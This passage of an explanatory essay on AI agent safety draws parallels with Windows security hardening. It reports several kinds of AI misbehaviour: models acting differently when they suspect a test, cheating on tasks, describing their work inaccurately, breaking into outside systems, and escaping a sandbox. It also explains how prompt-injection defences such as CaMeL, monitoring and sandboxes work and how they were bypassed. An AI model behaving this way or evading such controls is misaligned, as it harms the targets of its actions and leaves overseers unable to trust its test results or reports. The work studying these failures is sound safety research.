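The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero. The tests can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. This matters little if the failures are misplaced temporary files, which would annoy some customers, but 100,000 break-ins would be a catastrophe.

Anthropic's search of its own records gives some idea of how rare a serious failure can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 such transcripts would have about a 19% chance of including a break-in. After a fourth break-in came to light,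 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

Small tests are imprecise even when failures are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), which is consistent with any true rate from about 11% to 35%.

The calculation also assumes that tests are independent, but many test suites repeat a small number of scenarios. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. The published percentages are consistent with 250 runs in total, which would mean Astra cheated twice. If the 250 runs were independent, its true rate could be between 0.1% and 2.9%. The real uncertainty is larger because five runs of the same variant provide less information than runs of five different variants.

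Finally, the tests must resemble what customers do. A lab can partly avoid this requirement by monitoring real use, which provides far more data than any test. Anthropic reported that certain kinds of misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1 appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue its own goal. That is reassuring about motive, but 0.01% of a billion outputs is 100,000, and the figure includes only the misbehaviour that the monitor detected.

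### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, whereas a flaw in Windows worked the same way for Microsoft's testers as for an attacker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often when the test involved shutdown or high autonomy. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the rate tripled.

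In the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make most of the results worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test runs. Of 10,000 clean results, only 400 are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the same formula, 400 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.75%, or 7.5 million failures in a billion uses where the model doesn't suspect a test. This is 25 times the earlier limit.

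That is probably too pessimistic. A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, it could not tell the two apart, and its test results would be a good guide to its ordinary behaviour. Labs therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined this more directly, using four models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. When the software around them was realistic enough, the models could distinguish tests from real use little better than chance. But all four were older than Mythos 5.2, so the result may already be out of date.

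Researchers can also estimate from a model's internal activations whether it is treating a text as a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) did this with simple formulas called linear probes, pointing out that asking a model whether it is in a test may itself suggest that it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need access to models' internals, because tests based only on outputs are becoming less reliable.

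Anthropic has used internal readings to judge how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested influences its behavior. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the influence makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

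A model's belief that it is being watched or tested could make its behaviour better or worse. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that had been told not to write code. The model wondered whether anyone would know if it did, worked out that a checker could see, and obeyed. A test would record good behaviour, but without the checker the model would no longer have that reason to obey. Mythos 5, by contrast, often justified its attacks by deciding, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 wrongly concluded this in July.

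The best available estimate of the effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a few days' work by one researcher. peralice added one line to the start of a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
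|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 40% less than the older one without the line and 87% less with it. Someone who ran only the obvious test, with the line included, would greatly overestimate the improvement without it. The experiment covered one task and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked because it had been the most telling in earlier work, and the post calls the findings "very tentative".

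Anthropic and AISI have had the same disagreement on a larger scale. Both found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in recreations of the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. peralice's figures suggest that both contribute. If suspicion also cut misbehaviour fivefold in the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2's rate without suspicion would be about 15% rather than 3.1%, still well below Mythos 5's 39%. This is a rough guess, because nobody has published the equivalent experiment for the sandbox test.

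peralice ran into another difficulty that has nothing to do with suspicion. Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest on most of a wider set of tasks, and the few cases that the automatic grader marked as cheating looked like errors by the grader. They looked that way because the model had described its solutions inaccurately, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. A tester who relied on the model's own account would have counted those failures as passes.

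### Arguing from more than test results

No number of clean tests can prove that a behaviour is gone, so a lab needs other reasons to believe that it is. The best reason would be knowing the cause. If a lab could show that one set of training tasks had produced a behaviour, and that removing those tasks prevented it, the lab would have some grounds for confidence about situations it had never tested. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It appeared only in December, so it is too early to judge how useful it will be.

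Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. It draws first on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, and how the company trained the models in question, and only then on the tests. Combining evidence in this way is sensible because a mistake in one kind need not affect the others. However, past experience is less useful when models change quickly, and the report lists the possibility that Anthropic underestimates how often models suspect they are being tested.

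The report makes a weaker claim about faults that appear only in certain circumstances. It argues that their expected harm is low, not that they are very unlikely, and concedes that some may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The 2026 break-ins were faults of roughly this kind, since the models attacked real organisations in some tests and behaved acceptably in most others. For these faults, Anthropic's case depends partly on being able to limit the damage when a model misbehaves.

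## Building safeguards around a model that may misbehave

Microsoft added protections to Windows XP that help even when a computer is missing the latest fixes, so it didn't rely on finding every flaw either. *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* gives as one reason that customers often tested an update before installing it, which left their computers exposed in the meantime. A lab that doesn't fully trust a model can take much the same approach by limiting what the software around the model allows.

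### How Microsoft limited the damage

The simplest protection was to turn off services and features by default. A service is a program that runs in the background, and if it accepts messages from the network, attackers can use it to get in even if the computer's owner never uses it. Windows Server 2003 disabled more than 20 services that Windows 2000 Server had run by default, or gave them fewer privileges, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Gets Specific on Windows 2003 Security* (2003). Microsoft's *IIS Installs in a Locked-Down Mode* explains that the system's web server delivered only static pages until an administrator turned on other features. Code Red had attacked an add-on for searching websites, so a server with these settings would not have passed the worm's request to the faulty code. But customers who needed the add-on were as exposed as before once they turned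 it on.

Windows XP had a firewall from the start, but it was off by default and many users never found it. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned it on for every network connection. The firewall tracked connections the computer had started, let in the replies, and dropped unsolicited messages. In *Part 2*, Microsoft's guide to the changes, Andersen and Abella (2004) wrote that the firewall would have greatly reduced the impact of the Blaster worm even on unpatched computers. That is plausible, because Blaster spread through the kind of unsolicited remote request that the firewall blocked by default.

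The firewall also blocked some useful traffic. Administrators could no longer manage computers remotely until they opened a port, and Microsoft warned developers to expect major disruption, as Internet News' *Microsoft* reported. The firewall allowed all outgoing connections, so it did little about programs already on the computer, and a user who installed a malicious program could still lose every file to it.

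Memory protections help after an attacker has reached a flaw such as the overflow that Code Red exploited. Service Pack 2 let Windows mark areas of memory as data, so the processor would not run instructions an attacker had put there. Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* listed only two processor families that supported this at the time.

Attackers adapted by stringing together fragments of the program's own instructions, which the processor would still run. Microsoft later began loading programs at unpredictable addresses so that attackers wouldn't know where to find the fragments. If the code could be in any of 256 places, a guess would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and a wrong guess would usually crash the program. An attacker could still use the flaw to take a server offline, but taking control of it would be much harder.

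### The same precautions for agents

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. It works whether an attacker has tricked an agent or the agent misbehaves on its own. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the agents in AISI's test never had to escape their sandbox, because they already had access they weren't authorized to use. An agent that looks things up online needs to read web pages but rarely needs to open accounts.

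It is hard to know in advance what a task will require. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan as it learns more. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of them, but only 8% when a filter chose its tools at the start, because the filter had removed tools that it needed later. The filter also cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 4%, but an agent that can do so little is hard to misuse anyway.

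An isolated test environment protects everyone outside it as long as the isolation holds. But it is less realistic, since a test without internet access shows little about how an agent behaves online. Isolation fails when someone leaves a connection open, as Anthropic's testing partner did, or when the barrier has a flaw, as OpenAI's package service did. A script that tried to reach an outside server before each run would have caught the partner's mistake, but probably not the flaw in OpenAI's service.

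Human approval is best suited to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records, sending money or publishing software. It works only if the person reads the request. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce approval requests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action could complete only 24% of the tasks without approval. They then used software that labeled data as trusted or untrusted, passed the label on to anything derived from that data, and asked for approval only when an action broke a rule about the labels. An agent that planned around these rules completed 59%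 of the tasks without approval.

A person could also approve a source once, so that ten jobs listed in a colleague's email needed one approval instead of ten. The results depend on people rejecting every attack they are asked to approve, which is optimistic given what the researchers say about fatigue. The labels can't show that an agent has misunderstood its task, so they replace approval only as a defence against attackers.

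Logging lets a lab find out what happened and warn the victims, but it doesn't prevent misbehavior by itself. If a program checks the logs as they arrive, they can also help stop a run in progress. Logging hardly limits an agent's usefulness, though the logs may contain customers' private data. Logs don't help if nobody checks them. Anthropic had a record of the false tip to the Philadelphia police for more than two months before anyone at the company noticed it.

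Finally, a lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with its research model in July. This prevents further harm but doesn't recover stolen data or remove a malicious package already installed on other computers. Customers who depend on the model may also have to switch to an older one that is less capable or behaves worse.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft tried to balance autonomy against risk in an agent that helps run cloud services. Human review limited what the agent could do alone, while giving it permanent credentials increased the risk. Microsoft settled on putting the controls in the software that carries out the agent's actions, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement.

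### A guarantee against injected instructions

Most defences against prompt injection make an attack less likely to succeed. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design that rules out some attacks, because the text an agent reads cannot add to its list of actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL uses two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague called Julie. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, roughly like this:

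```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("Julie", summary)
```

The reader is a second model that can read the notes but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, records where each piece of data came from, and checks any security rules before using a tool.

If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to email them to an outside address, the reader may obey it, but it can only write text. The program contains one email command, and the planning model has already chosen the recipient, so the attacker can spoil the summary but can't add an action. A security rule can also stop the interpreter from sending private notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

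This holds however badly the reader behaves. Engineers can inspect the interpreter's code without predicting what a model will do, just as Microsoft's engineers could inspect a length check. But they still have to trust the user, the planning model and the tools.

The guarantee can make a system less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. CaMeL's score is probably too low, because the researchers had to adapt its code for the comparison, and Li and colleagues describe its performance on AgentDojo as still high. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this kind at up to 30%.

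AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well, since only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on 60 tasks that all require this, and it blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and a plan written before the agent has seen the page may not include that step. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested are now old, but a better planner would still have to anticipate what the agent would find.

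Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found a gap in the guarantee. One agent passed a summary of job applicants to another as part of an instruction to send it to Julie. The summary contained an attacker's request, which the second agent treated as coming from its user, so it emailed the data to an outsider as well. Both agents were using CaMeL. The researchers closed the gap by making agents pass data separately from instructions. In 949 attacks on each model, they recorded these success rates:

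| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL with data passed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A company that expects determined attackers still has good reason to want CaMeL's guarantee, even though none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3%, and the attacks were standard ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that testers who adapted their attacks broke every frontier model in a large trial.

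Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with a branch for each situation it could foresee. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 28% on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The second figure overstates how well the system would work in practice, since something would have to pick out the successful attempt.

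Foerster and colleagues also tricked the protected agent without adding an action to its plan. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included closing such notices. Attackers had got around Microsoft's memory protection in a similar way, by reusing instructions already in the program.

Much of the loss in usefulness may come from how strict the rules are. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules for a related design on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the stricter set and 62.5% under the looser one, while attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. The looser set offers a much better tradeoff, though blocking nearly all attacks in a benchmark is weaker than a guarantee.

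### How much of the trouble in 2026 these measures address

CaMeL would have done little about the main incidents of 2026, because they didn't start with injected instructions. The models doing the planning chose the attacks, and CaMeL assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. Simpler precautions would have been more useful:

| Incident | Precaution that would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
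| Hugging Face break-in | A package service with no route to the internet |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | A check for internet access before each run |
| AISI's test | Read-only web access, or approval before an agent contacts anyone |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Approval before an agent submits a form |

Safeguards around the model are the best reply to the objection that nobody can reliably repair a learned behaviour. Labs could have prevented most of the known harm without changing their models, and the precautions required no new research. The labs and their testers used some of these precautions in some places but lacked a process for applying them everywhere. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle was meant to solve the same problem.

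The right precaution is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and containment will get harder. A sandbox is software and has its own vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's Astra could break out of a well-defended browser. Unlike Blaster, which never got better at attacking firewalls, models tend to get better at finding flaws with each new generation. A lab therefore has to test its sandbox against the model it is about to put inside, but the lab knows least about what a new model can do when it first tests that model.

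### Harm that safeguards cannot reach

Software can block an action only if its rules distinguish that action from legitimate ones. A coding agent must be able to change files in a customer's project, so the operating system won't stop it from deleting a week's work there or writing insecure code. An email assistant must be able to send replies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that hidden text in a message could alter the assistant's draft so that it leaks private information or carries a new injection to the user's colleagues. A person could check every draft, but the assistant would then save them much less time.

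These designs also depend on the user being honest. If a criminal asks an agent to write a convincing fraudulent email, CaMeL will protect the task from outside interference but won't block it. To stop such misuse, labs have to rely on the model's refusals, filters on what it reads and writes, and account closures. Those defences can fail, and they obstruct honest users such as security researchers, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

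These safeguards don't bind people who download an open-weight model, because they can run it without filters or logs and retrain it to stop refusing. Careful businesses can still add their own protections. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia on evaluating and controlling such models, but the guidance helps only those who want to use them safely.

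The developer can publish a better-behaved version, much as Microsoft published patches. Even customers who were slow to install the Code Red patch stood to benefit from it, but someone who uses an open model to attack others has every reason to keep the old version. Hosting companies could stop offering the model, which would matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run them. But copies will remain, and more people will be able to run them as hardware gets cheaper.
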